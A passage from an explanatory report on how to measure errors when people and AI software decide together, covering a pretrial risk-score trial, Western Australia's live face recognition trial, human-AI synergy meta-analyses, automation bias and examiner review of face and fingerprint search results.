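Software alone is harder to assess because it made no decisions in the trial. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the method, calls such a system "offline". When the judge and the software agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't show which errs less. When the judge releases someone for whom the software recommended bail, the outcome shows which was right. The answer is unknown only when the judge demanded bail and the software would have released the person.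 The researchers calculate the comparison twice, resolving those cases as favourably as possible to the software and then as unfavourably as possible, and the true difference lies between the two results. The more the judge and the software agree, the narrower the range. The same test can be applied afterwards to any other program that can produce a decision for each case.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA is a formula that uses criminal history and age to score an arrestee's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The data covered 1,891 first-arrest cases. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't. They demanded cash bail at almost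 the same rate either way, about 25%. The recommendation therefore had some influence on the judges, but the researchers found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or total errors.

The software alone was harsher, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases. It produced substantially more false positives than the judges, even on the assumptions most favourable to it. The answer stays unknown in only 89 of the 943 cases in the judge-alone group. Llama 3, an open language model given the same background facts, also recommended needless bail far more often than the judges. There was no clear overall difference in false negatives between either program and the judges.

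Whether this makes the judges better depends on how bad each kind of error is. For new crimes generally, the data showed judges to be better than the PSA only if a needless bail demand was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio the result was ambiguous, and the data did not show the PSA to be better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated the corresponding ratio at 1.63 for missed court dates and only 0.35 for violent crime, so for violent crime the judges did better even if the two errors counted equally. But violent crime followed in only about 5% of cases, and the PSA also recommends bail for people likely to miss court. The violence measure counts bail for such people as an error unless they would also have committed a violent crime. The finding about needless bail is therefore firmer than any claim that the judges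 were more accurate overall.

The researchers call these results an illustration because they had only about 40% of the trial's cases. The design assumes that a recommendation in one case doesn't influence the judge in the next. Restricting the data to first arrests makes this more believable, but a judge who sees half the scores could still learn how the formula tends to rate people and apply that to the other half, which would hide some of the formula's effect. The definition of an error has a deeper limit, because the method counts a demand for bail as correct if a man would commit a crime with or without bail, even though the demand didn't prevent the crime.

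### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

An office that knows how many mistakes it made can still present them in very different ways. From June to October 2026, police in Western Australia tested live face recognition in public places. Cameras on or near a marked van compared passers-by with a list of people the police were looking for, and officers checked each alert before acting. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives the figures for the first three months, and the Western Australia Police Force's page *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final totals.

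| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The force published the share of scanned faces that set off a wrong alert, about 1 in 153,000, and described it as "reflecting a high level of system accuracy". That share is close to the false positive rate, and it is the right figure for a passer-by who wants to know the risk of a wrong alert per scan. An officer looking at an alert needs the share of alerts that pointed to the wrong person, which was about 1 in 32. Both figures come from the same nine mistakes. The share of faces is tiny mainly because almost nobody who walks past a police van is on the list.

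The share of wrong alerts also depends on the crowd. At the Perth Royal Show the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, far fewer per face than in the trial as a whole. If wrong alerts were as frequent per face there as elsewhere, one or two of the 15 alerts, about 10%, would have been wrong. None of these shares is precise, because there were so few errors. Nine wrong alerts in 292 (3.1%) is compatible with a true figure from about 1.5% to 6%, so the fall from 3.8% to 3.1% is no evidence that the system improved during the trial.

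Neither percentage covers misses. The list held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*, but the force's results don't include how many of them walked past the cameras without an alert. The force set what it calls a conservative threshold to reduce wrong alerts, which would tend to increase misses. Police could estimate the miss rate with planted test cases, by adding volunteers to the list, having them walk past the cameras on busy days, and counting how many trigger no alert.

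The number of errors also depends on which step of the investigation is counted. Police commissioner Col Blanch said that officers spoke to the person after each of the nine wrong alerts and arrested none of them, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). By that account, the hybrid of camera and officer made no wrongful arrests from wrong alerts, but it led police to speak to nine people by mistake. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, sensibly recommends that police publish wrong alerts as a share of scans and of all alerts, the interventions that followed, and any serious errors discovered later.

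Comparing error rates between groups requires knowing how many people from each group were scanned. London's Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, according to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Eight out of ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds, though the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is surprising depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. Chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten about 1% of the time if that share was 40%, and about 30% of the time if it was two-thirds.

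### Convictions, arrests, appeals and money

Bill Rowlings, who heads Civil Liberties Australia, rejected the Western Australian percentage. Infobae reports his view that the error rate will be clear only once the courts have dealt with the 122 people arrested, and that it will be 50% if half of them aren't convicted. He is right that counting errors against all the faces scanned makes the system look more accurate than it is. But convictions don't measure whether the camera identified people correctly. Of the 79 arrests in the first three months, 36 involved outstanding warrants. If the camera correctly identifies a woman with a warrant and a court later acquits her, his test would count that correct match as an error. It would also leave out the nine people whom police questioned by mistake and didn't arrest.

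Arrests are a poor substitute for the truth as well. They can be circular evidence, since an office may count an arrest as proof that its software was right when officers made the arrest because of the software. They also miss offences unevenly. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites research suggesting that the gap between offending and arrest is not random. If 10% of people in each of two districts commit some offence in a year, but police catch half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other, the arrest rates are 5% and 2.5%. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, and a test against arrest records will score it as correct, however many records are added.

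The share of decisions overturned on appeal depends on who appeals. Suppose one office wrongly accuses 300 of 1,000 people, a tenth of them appeal, and two-thirds of those win. Only 2% of its decisions are overturned. A second office wrongly accuses 100 of 1,000, but it explains clearly in its letters how to object, so half of them appeal and two-thirds of those win. This office looks worse because 3.3% of its decisions are overturned. Appeals also don't reveal missed cases, because nobody appeals against a decision not to accuse them. Appeals are more useful in a randomised trial where every accused person gets the same letter and the same help, because a difference in successful appeals is then more likely to reflect a difference in decisions.

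The amount of money an office recovers is easy to add up, but it doesn't show how often the office errs. One company's $2 million mistake can outweigh the errors of a thousand households, so an office can recover more by pursuing large sums while it accuses more innocent people and misses more small frauds. The total may also include money that was never owed. A taxpayer who gets a mistaken demand for $300 may pay it because an accountant would charge more to fight it, and the office then counts her payment as a success.

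## Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Researchers call it augmentation when reviewers decide better with software than they did without it, and synergy when reviewers and software together do better than either would alone. Augmentation may be all that matters where the law requires a person to decide. If an office is free to choose between reviewers, software and a hybrid, a hybrid without synergy is hard to defend on accuracy, because the better of the two would have done at least as well alone.

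### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The experiments scored performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Hedges' g also includes a correction for small samples. If unaided reviewers average 70% correct and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of five points, to 75%. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

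On average across the experiments, hybrids did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, a pattern that can arise when disappointing results go unpublished.

Results varied widely around these averages. In 315 comparisons that scored accuracy on decision tasks, the hybrid beat both people alone and AI alone in 140, or 44%. An office can't predict its own result from the average, and it shouldn't assume that a hybrid will outperform both.

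Hybrids fell short of the better of the two by 0.27 on decision tasks, where people choose between options or give a number. They were ahead by 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing a summary, but with only 34 comparisons that gain could be chance. Investigation involves some creation, such as drafting a report, but its most serious errors come from decisions. Most accusations take a yes-or-no form, and on tasks with a yes-or-no answer the shortfall was 0.53.

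Many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that including a person may still be worthwhile if she prevents rare but very serious errors, even when the software alone is right more often.

### Which of the two is better alone?

The AI alone did better than people alone in 249 of the 370 comparisons, and in those the hybrids scored 0.54 below the AI. People alone did better in the other 121, and there the hybrids scored 0.46 above them. Seeing the AI's output raised people's scores in both groups, but adding a person improved on the AI only in the second.

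Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who kept the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Of the two tasks, spotting fake reviews is closer to fraud work. The AI alone got 73 of every 100 reviews right and people working with it got 69, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That seems plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

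More accurate software is also harder for a reviewer to improve on, because it leaves fewer mistakes to correct. Suppose software gets 90% of cases right and a reviewer, who has the last word, corrects half of its mistakes. She gains five cases in every 100. If she also spoils more than five of the 90 right answers, about one in 18, the results are worse than the software's alone. If the software is right 99% of the time and she still corrects half of its mistakes, the limit falls to about one right answer in 200.

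### Did newer AI change the result?

The losses came mainly from the older studies. The average difference between the combination and the better of the two alone was −0.56 for work published in 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, but 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. Neither of the last two averages differs clearly from zero, and their intervals are wide (−0.39 to 0.42 for 2022), so the later studies are compatible with either a moderate gain or a moderate loss.

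Improvements in AI have not so far produced synergy, at least on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. On decision tasks the AI alone clearly beat people, and the older experiments also showed losses when that was the case.

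Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, fewer than one in ten, included the AI working alone. The rest can't show synergy.

AI agents found the papers for the update, read them and extracted the numbers, which is an unusual weakness. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong figures. The checks were small, and two models can make the same mistake.

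Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, put part of the blame on the experiments. In the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, they found that a typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback on the right answers, and so had little chance of working out when the AI was reliable. Only ten of the papers included such feedback.

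Where participants got feedback, people and AI together averaged 0.12 against the better of the two, compared with −0.17 where they didn't. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its output, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero, and the 0.30 comes from just 24 comparisons. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. The direction held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, which strengthens the case for feedback somewhat, but it still needs to be tested in a randomized trial.

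### A tournament in which the teams came out ahead

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found synergy even against a very demanding standard. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI agents as teammates. On the questions teams answered jointly, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and explanation, and gave a final answer.

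| | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent for each question, picked after the fact | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The 77.6% figure counts the AI as correct whenever either agent was right, though nobody could have known in advance which agent to choose. The teams beat it because the players knew some answers that both agents had missed and occasionally worked out an answer that nobody had proposed. With practice, teams also got better at choosing between agents that disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% by the end.

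Most investigations offer worse conditions for combining people and AI than the quiz did. The question writers looked for subjects where people and AI have different weaknesses, whereas a benefit reviewer often reads the same data as the software. A quiz player may also recognise the right answer as soon as someone suggests it, but an auditor who is told that a return is probably false can't tell whether that is right without checking. The closest match in an investigation is probably a lead that staff can confirm quickly, such as the name of a company's hidden owner.

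The comparison wasn't equal in cost either, since a team could have three people and two agents. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models are stronger, and agents running on them would leave players fewer mistakes to correct.

### Accepting wrong outputs and overriding right ones

A reviewer can accept a wrong output or override a correct one. Either mistake can produce a false positive or a false negative, depending on what the software recommended.

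| Software's output | Reviewer accepts it | Reviewer overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Flags an honest case | False accusation | Mistake corrected |
| Flags a real offence | Offence caught | Offence missed |
| Passes an honest case | Honest person left alone | False accusation |
| Passes a real offence | Offence missed | Mistake corrected |

If the reviewer sees only flagged cases, she never sees the cases in the bottom two rows. She will then make more false accusations if she accepts flags too readily, and miss more offences if she overrides them too readily.

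Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can persist even when people check more. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4, told them that the model was usually but not always right, and let them research its claims online. Participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

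People can also be too reluctant to follow good advice, sometimes because they worry about how following it will look to others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to sort images with AI recommendations. An evaluator would help decide who got more work at double the pay. All the workers knew the evaluator would see their accuracy, and some knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. Almog assigned workers to the two groups at random, so the visibility caused the drop in accuracy.

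Sorting images is very different from investigating fraud, but the result matters to managers who monitor agreement rates to catch rubber-stamping, because reviewers may respond to this monitoring by rejecting correct recommendations.

### Lie detection and policing

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021), in *How humans impair automated deception detection performance*, tested human review of a model's verdicts on a task similar to an investigative interview. They collected 1,640 truthful and deceptive answers about people's plans and trained a model to tell them apart. Human judges then saw the model's verdict and, depending on the condition, could either overrule it completely or only adjust it.

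When judges overruled the model, accuracy fell back to chance level. Adjusting its judgments did less harm but didn't improve accuracy. Kleinberg and Verschuere point to truth bias, the tendency to assume that people are telling the truth. A reviewer with this bias clears liars whom the model had caught, which raises false negatives. The same bias can also lead the reviewer to clear honest people whom the model had wrongly called liars, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether such a reviewer is useful.

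A later experiment by some of the same researchers found a similar reluctance. According to PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, people wrongly rejected the AI's judgement when it labelled a statement a lie with high confidence, perhaps because falsely accusing someone has social consequences. The participants had nothing at stake and saw only written text. A real investigator could question the speaker or check the story, and that evidence might make her overrides much more accurate than the participants' were.

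Police officers may treat advice differently depending on whether they already agree with it. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding an explanation did not affect their trust.

An officer who followed advice only when he already agreed with it would make the same decisions he would have made alone. The software would correct none of his mistakes, though the record might list many of them as confirmed by the software. He would also ignore its bad advice whenever his own view was sound. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers' discretion can catch faulty recommendations, but that it also limits how far a fair system can be expected to correct human bias.

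Selective adherence is a more troubling version, in which an official follows advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands. They found no general automation bias, since participants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from software or an expert. The pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants, which took place soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits that may have made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence is therefore mixed, but an office should still check whether its reviewers override flags equally often for different groups.

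### Which remedies reduce which error?

Making a reviewer record her own view before she sees the software's output should mainly reduce the acceptance of wrong outputs, since she can't simply copy them. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that people who hadn't seen a model's answers did better on the questions it got wrong than people who had. Answering first can also make people stubborn. In the quiz tournaments, when a team's first answer was wrong and one agent repeated it, the team failed to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. Every team had to answer first, so Gor and colleagues can't show whether seeing the agents' answers earlier would have been better or worse.

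Another approach is to show the reviewer a case for each possible answer. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 192 people and a model that was right on 75% of the questions. Participants who read arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, but had no overall advantage. A tax office might accept that result if its main concern was false flags.

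The evidence for hiding confidence scores is indirect. In the tournaments, players who relied on the agents' confidence were right only 52.3% of the time, and in the 2024 meta-analysis, displaying confidence had no significant effect on synergy. Hiding a poorly calibrated score should stop reviewers from deferring to a wrong output because its score is high, but hiding a well-calibrated one would remove information that could prevent a bad override. An office should therefore check how often high-scoring flags are right before deciding whether to hide the scores.

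Feedback could reduce both errors, because a reviewer who is told how her cases turned out can learn when to trust the software over her own judgment. But appeals expose only wrongful accusations, so from ordinary cases she may learn to accuse less often without learning to recognise fraud.

Planted test cases could fill that gap if the office told the reviewer afterwards which ones she got wrong. If every planted case is wrongly flagged, she may learn to distrust all flags and start clearing real offences, so the office should plant well-disguised offences too. This is an inference from the work on feedback, as none of the experiments above tested planted errors.

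Limiting reviewers' workload is meant to reduce automation bias. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that mental load makes the bias worse. A reviewer with fewer files should therefore accept fewer wrong outputs, though the finding doesn't establish how many files are too many.

Explanations have a mixed record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis or to the Dutch officers. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of comparisons. The content of an explanation seems to matter, since quiz teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. They were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations or echoed the question's wording, though these features were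 weaker signs of a right answer than sound reasoning. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, argue that in law enforcement the benefit depends on the officer, the task and the organisation. An explanation is most likely to reduce both errors if it names a document that the reviewer can open and check.

An office can also give people and AI separate parts of a task, so that nobody reviews a finished decision. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work this way in advance. In one, a model classified the images for which its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted a person would have, and passed on the rest. Together, people and the AI got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, physical therapists told a model which features of a patient's movement mattered,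 and the model then made the assessment. Together they got 93% right, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries drafted by AI, and the results were slightly worse than the summaries people wrote alone.

The 2026 update also found more synergy where people and AI divided the work, though the comparison was exploratory. The therapists' method would suit a benefit office, where a caseworker could phone the employer, enter the correct pay dates and let the software recalculate the claim.

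## How well do examiners catch false matches from face and fingerprint searches?

Police forces and passport offices use software to search databases of faces and fingerprints for possible matches, and an examiner then decides whether any of them is right. In laboratory studies, researchers know who is in every photograph, so they can measure how often examiners accept a false match and how often they miss a true one.

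### How a one-to-many search works

A one-to-many search compares an image of an unknown person (the probe), such as a frame from a shop's security camera, with a collection of images of known people (the gallery), such as driving licence photographs. Software computes a similarity score between the probe and each gallery image, then produces a candidate list of either every image that scores above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest-scoring images. The examiner compares the candidates with the probe and picks one or rejects them all.

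A search that returns a fixed number of candidates does so even when the person in the probe isn't in the gallery. Every candidate is then a non-mate, meaning an image of someone else, and the only right answer is to reject the whole list.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) cites a US government test in which leading programs searched 1.6 million police photographs. The right person appeared among the top ten candidates in 80% to 97% of searches, depending on the program, and programs have improved a great deal since then. But an examiner can still reject the right person or accept a wrong one, who may then become a suspect.

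### Why larger galleries and better software make the task harder

The best lookalike among the strangers in a gallery resembles the person in the probe more closely as the gallery grows. The closest of 500 strangers is typically a one-in-500 lookalike, and the closest of 24,000 is typically a one-in-24,000 lookalike. If the right person is in the gallery, his score doesn't change with its size, so the gap between his score and the best stranger's narrows.

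*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) used police booking photographs to measure how similar a probe, the photo being searched, is to the closest image of a different person. On a scale where identical templates score 1, the average similarity was 0.18 in a gallery of 500 images, 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of 24,000. Real galleries are far larger. A Michigan search that led to a wrongful arrest covered about 49 million photographs. The number of people in the gallery from the same demographic group as the person in the probe matters most, so adding women hardly affects a search for a man.

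Better software can also make the examiner's job harder. Argueta and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Clothier and colleagues that compared candidate lists from older and newer programs. Examiners given the newer programs' lists were less likely to pick the right person when the list included him and less likely to reject the list when it didn't. The newer lists contained more people whom a human could easily confuse with the person in the probe.

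In a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues, Australian government face examiners worked through lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. Longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications. An office that lengthens its lists to avoid missing the right person may therefore lose some of the benefit, because the examiner may fail to identify that person.

### Stricter thresholds leave fewer but harder false matches

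Edakoth and colleagues tested how well people review false matches at different thresholds. They took four commercial programs of similar accuracy and sorted each program's false matches into three bands. Pairs in the loosest band would pass a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 comparisons between different people, but would fail a threshold that lets through only one in 10,000. The strictest band ran from one in 100,000 to one in a million. They then picked the three highest-scoring pairs in each band, so reviewers faced its hardest cases.

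The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in face comparison. Each judged nine false matches and three true ones from a single program, without seeing what the program had decided. They accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest, which accounts for the fall in d' described earlier. Acceptance of false matches therefore more than doubled, while detection fell from 91.5% to 79%. The paper's discussion incorrectly describes detection as falling by more than half.

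A stricter threshold can still protect more people because it leaves far fewer false matches to review. Ten million comparisons between different people would produce about 10,000 false matches at a threshold of one in 1,000, and about 100 at one in 100,000. If reviewers accepted 8.5% of the first group and 21% of the second, they would accept 850 false matches at the looser threshold and 21 at the stricter one. Programs normally miss more true matches at stricter thresholds, but on the study's good-quality photographs none of the four missed more than about 1% at any threshold.

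The reviewers missed many more true pairs. They recognised only 67%, so a rule that required their agreement would have rejected a third of the true pairs. Reviewers would probably do better in ordinary cases, because the researchers chose the true pairs that each program scored lowest. Three-quarters of the pairs each volunteer saw were of different people, which may have encouraged them to answer "different", and the researchers also counted "not sure" as "different".

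Reviewers' results depended on which program had produced the false matches. In the strictest band, the published d' and criterion figures imply that volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the programs and 29% of those from another. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies should consider this when choosing software. This is reasonable, but each program contributed only three false pairs to that band, so one unusually convincing pair could explain much of the difference. An agency would need to test many more pairs before preferring one product to another.

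All the photographs were frontal and evenly lit. Security camera images are often worse, and the researchers expect reviewers to do even worse on false matches from very large galleries.

### Can a witness catch what the search got wrong?

Police sometimes put the candidate from a face search into a photo lineup beside "fillers", people they know to be innocent. If the witness picks the candidate, that may not be independent confirmation of the match, because the software selected him for his resemblance to the culprit and the witness may pick him for the same reason.

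Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each student studied a photograph of a "culprit" and then sorted eight other photographs into those that showed him and those that didn't. After a one-minute break, the student looked at six lineup photographs one at a time and answered yes or no to each. Some lineups included the culprit. The others replaced his photograph with the closest match showing a different person, drawn from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images, and kept the same five fillers.

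| Gallery that supplied the lookalike | Chose the lookalike | Chose a filler | Chose nobody (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

If the students who chose someone had picked at random, a sixth of their choices would have been the lookalike. That would be about 7% of lineups for the two smaller galleries, close to the actual figures, and about 10% for the largest gallery, half the actual figure.

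A witness's choice is therefore weaker evidence after a search of a larger gallery. When the culprit was in the lineup, students picked him about 54% of the time. Suppose police think the candidate is equally likely to be the culprit or an innocent lookalike. If he came from the gallery of 500, a witness's choice of him raises the chance that he is the culprit from 50% to about 87%. With the gallery of 24,000, the chance rises to only about 73%. Indiana now requires other evidence against a person found by face recognition before police can put him in a lineup.

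The students played witnesses, so these figures aren't error rates for examiners. An examiner would normally choose from the top candidates before any lineup, and might reject some of the lookalikes. All the faces were of African-American men, and the participants all came from one university. The result for the largest gallery is based on only 21 choices of a lookalike in 104 lineups, and two of its six culprits didn't appear in the first phase of the experiment, so the faces themselves may explain part of the rise.

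Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries made students more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence is weaker. Average confidence among students who chose someone was 5.8 out of 10 for the gallery of 500, 5.4 for 5,000 and 6.2 for 24,000. The difference between the smallest and largest galleries could easily be due to chance, and the averages include students who picked a filler.

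### Do trained examiners do better?

White and colleagues tested passport staff in Australia on lists of possible matches like those they used at work. The passport office searches its records to see whether an applicant already has a passport under another name, so a false positive casts suspicion on an honest applicant and a false negative lets a fraud through. For each list, the type of software the office used picked eight faces from more than a million passport photographs. Half the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant, often many years old. Participants had 18 seconds for each list.

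The 24 staff who checked lists as one part of processing applications got 48.1% right, almost the same as the 47.6% for 48 students and members of the public. Seven specialist examiners, who handled suspected frauds and had much more training, got 69.1%. Always answering that the applicant wasn't on the list would have scored 50% but caught no frauds. The ordinary staff thus made many errors of both kinds.

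The specialists did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they were about as likely as everyone else to say he was absent. Their expertise appears to protect honest applicants more than it prevents missed matches, though seven people are too few to be sure.

Years in the job made no measurable difference within either group of staff. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, which suggests that an office could gain a lot by testing people before assigning them this work. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) found that seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, scored 76% on the same kind of list, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance.

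True matches are rarer in real lists than in the test. White and colleagues cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, so an officer may go through hundreds of lists without seeing a true match. Experiments on identity checks have found that people miss more of what they're looking for when it is rare, so officers at work might catch an even smaller share of frauds than they did in the test.

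### What happens when the reviewer sees the software's answer?

A reviewer normally knows that the software proposed a match, because that is why she has the case. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of knowing an earlier decision on 376 volunteers, who rated pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" they were different people to "absolutely certain" they were the same. One group saw only the faces. The other groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed was the decision of a computer or of another human. Half of the volunteers in these groups saw a given pair labelled "same person", and the other half saw it labelled "different people".

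The labels shifted the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the scale but did not change their ability to tell true pairs from false ones (in signal detection terms, the criterion changed but d' did not). The effect was the same whether the supposed source was a computer or a human, even though the volunteers had said they trusted human identification less.

In a search, the label nearly always indicates a match. Suppose reviewers had the same d' as Edakoth's volunteers in the strictest band, 1.24, and a "match" label moved their criterion from 0.18 to −0.20, a shift invented for illustration. They would then recognise 79% of true matches instead of 67%, but they would also accept 34% of false ones instead of 21%. Edakoth's volunteers saw no label, so their figures may understate how many false matches reviewers accept when they see one.

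Telling people to disregard the software may not help. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed participants labels from a fictitious program that was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. People generally did worse when the label was wrong than when the program was undecided. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, point out that participants followed the labels even when told to ignore them. Hua and colleagues also found that people relied on the software more when they had to hurry. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a similar effect when masks made the faces harder to compare. A busy officer with a poor image is therefore most likely to repeat the software's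 mistake.

Software can also correct human mistakes. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), it helped people notice the rare pairs of different people, though it could also bias them. Whether the software's label helps overall depends on how often it is right on the cases people find hard. Labels are poorly suited to a reviewer whose job is to catch the software's false matches, because the label is always wrong on those pairs.

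In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 online participants a photograph of a robber and three candidates, with randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the face with the 98 looked most like the robber, but when they had to name the culprit, they chose the three candidates about equally often. A supposed criminal record had more influence on that choice. In a second task, participants most often picked the candidate who supposedly had a record of similar crimes, although the researchers had assigned that at random too.

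About three-quarters of participants in the scores task named one of the candidates as the robber, although the robber was not on the list. The participants were untrained and most did badly on an attention check, so professionals might be more careful. The experiment still shows that people given a candidate list can choose the best match instead of considering whether any of the faces is the right one.

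### Fingerprint searches and the order of the list

Fingerprint examiners work similarly. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) compares a print from a crime scene with a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints. Many are "close non-matches", which closely resemble the crime-scene print but come from a different person. As with faces, searching a large database finds them very efficiently, so an examiner's error rate on randomly chosen pairs would understate her error rate on search results.

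The order of the list can influence experts. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) ran AFIS searches and shuffled the results before giving them to working examiners. By Stewart and Kukucka's account, the examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. In real casework, prints are ranked by score, and the highest-scoring non-match is often the most convincing, so when a non-match tops the list, its position makes examiners even more likely to accept it.

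Some examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the list, which should reduce false positives that come from rank alone. But shuffling also removes information about where the true match is likely to be, so it works best with short lists. An examiner can look carefully at all of ten candidates, but with a hundred she may tire before she reaches the right one.

Facts about the case can bias examiners as well. Stewart and Kukucka describe an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged, this time after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier decisions. Both fingerprint experiments show that the same expert can reach different conclusions about the same prints, but neither gives an error rate for ordinary casework.

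Results for faces don't transfer directly to fingerprints, because people compare faces all their lives but need special training to compare prints. The untrained volunteers in the face studies are a reasonable stand-in for the many face reviewers who have no formal training, but not for fingerprint examiners.

### Sequential review or independent judgements?

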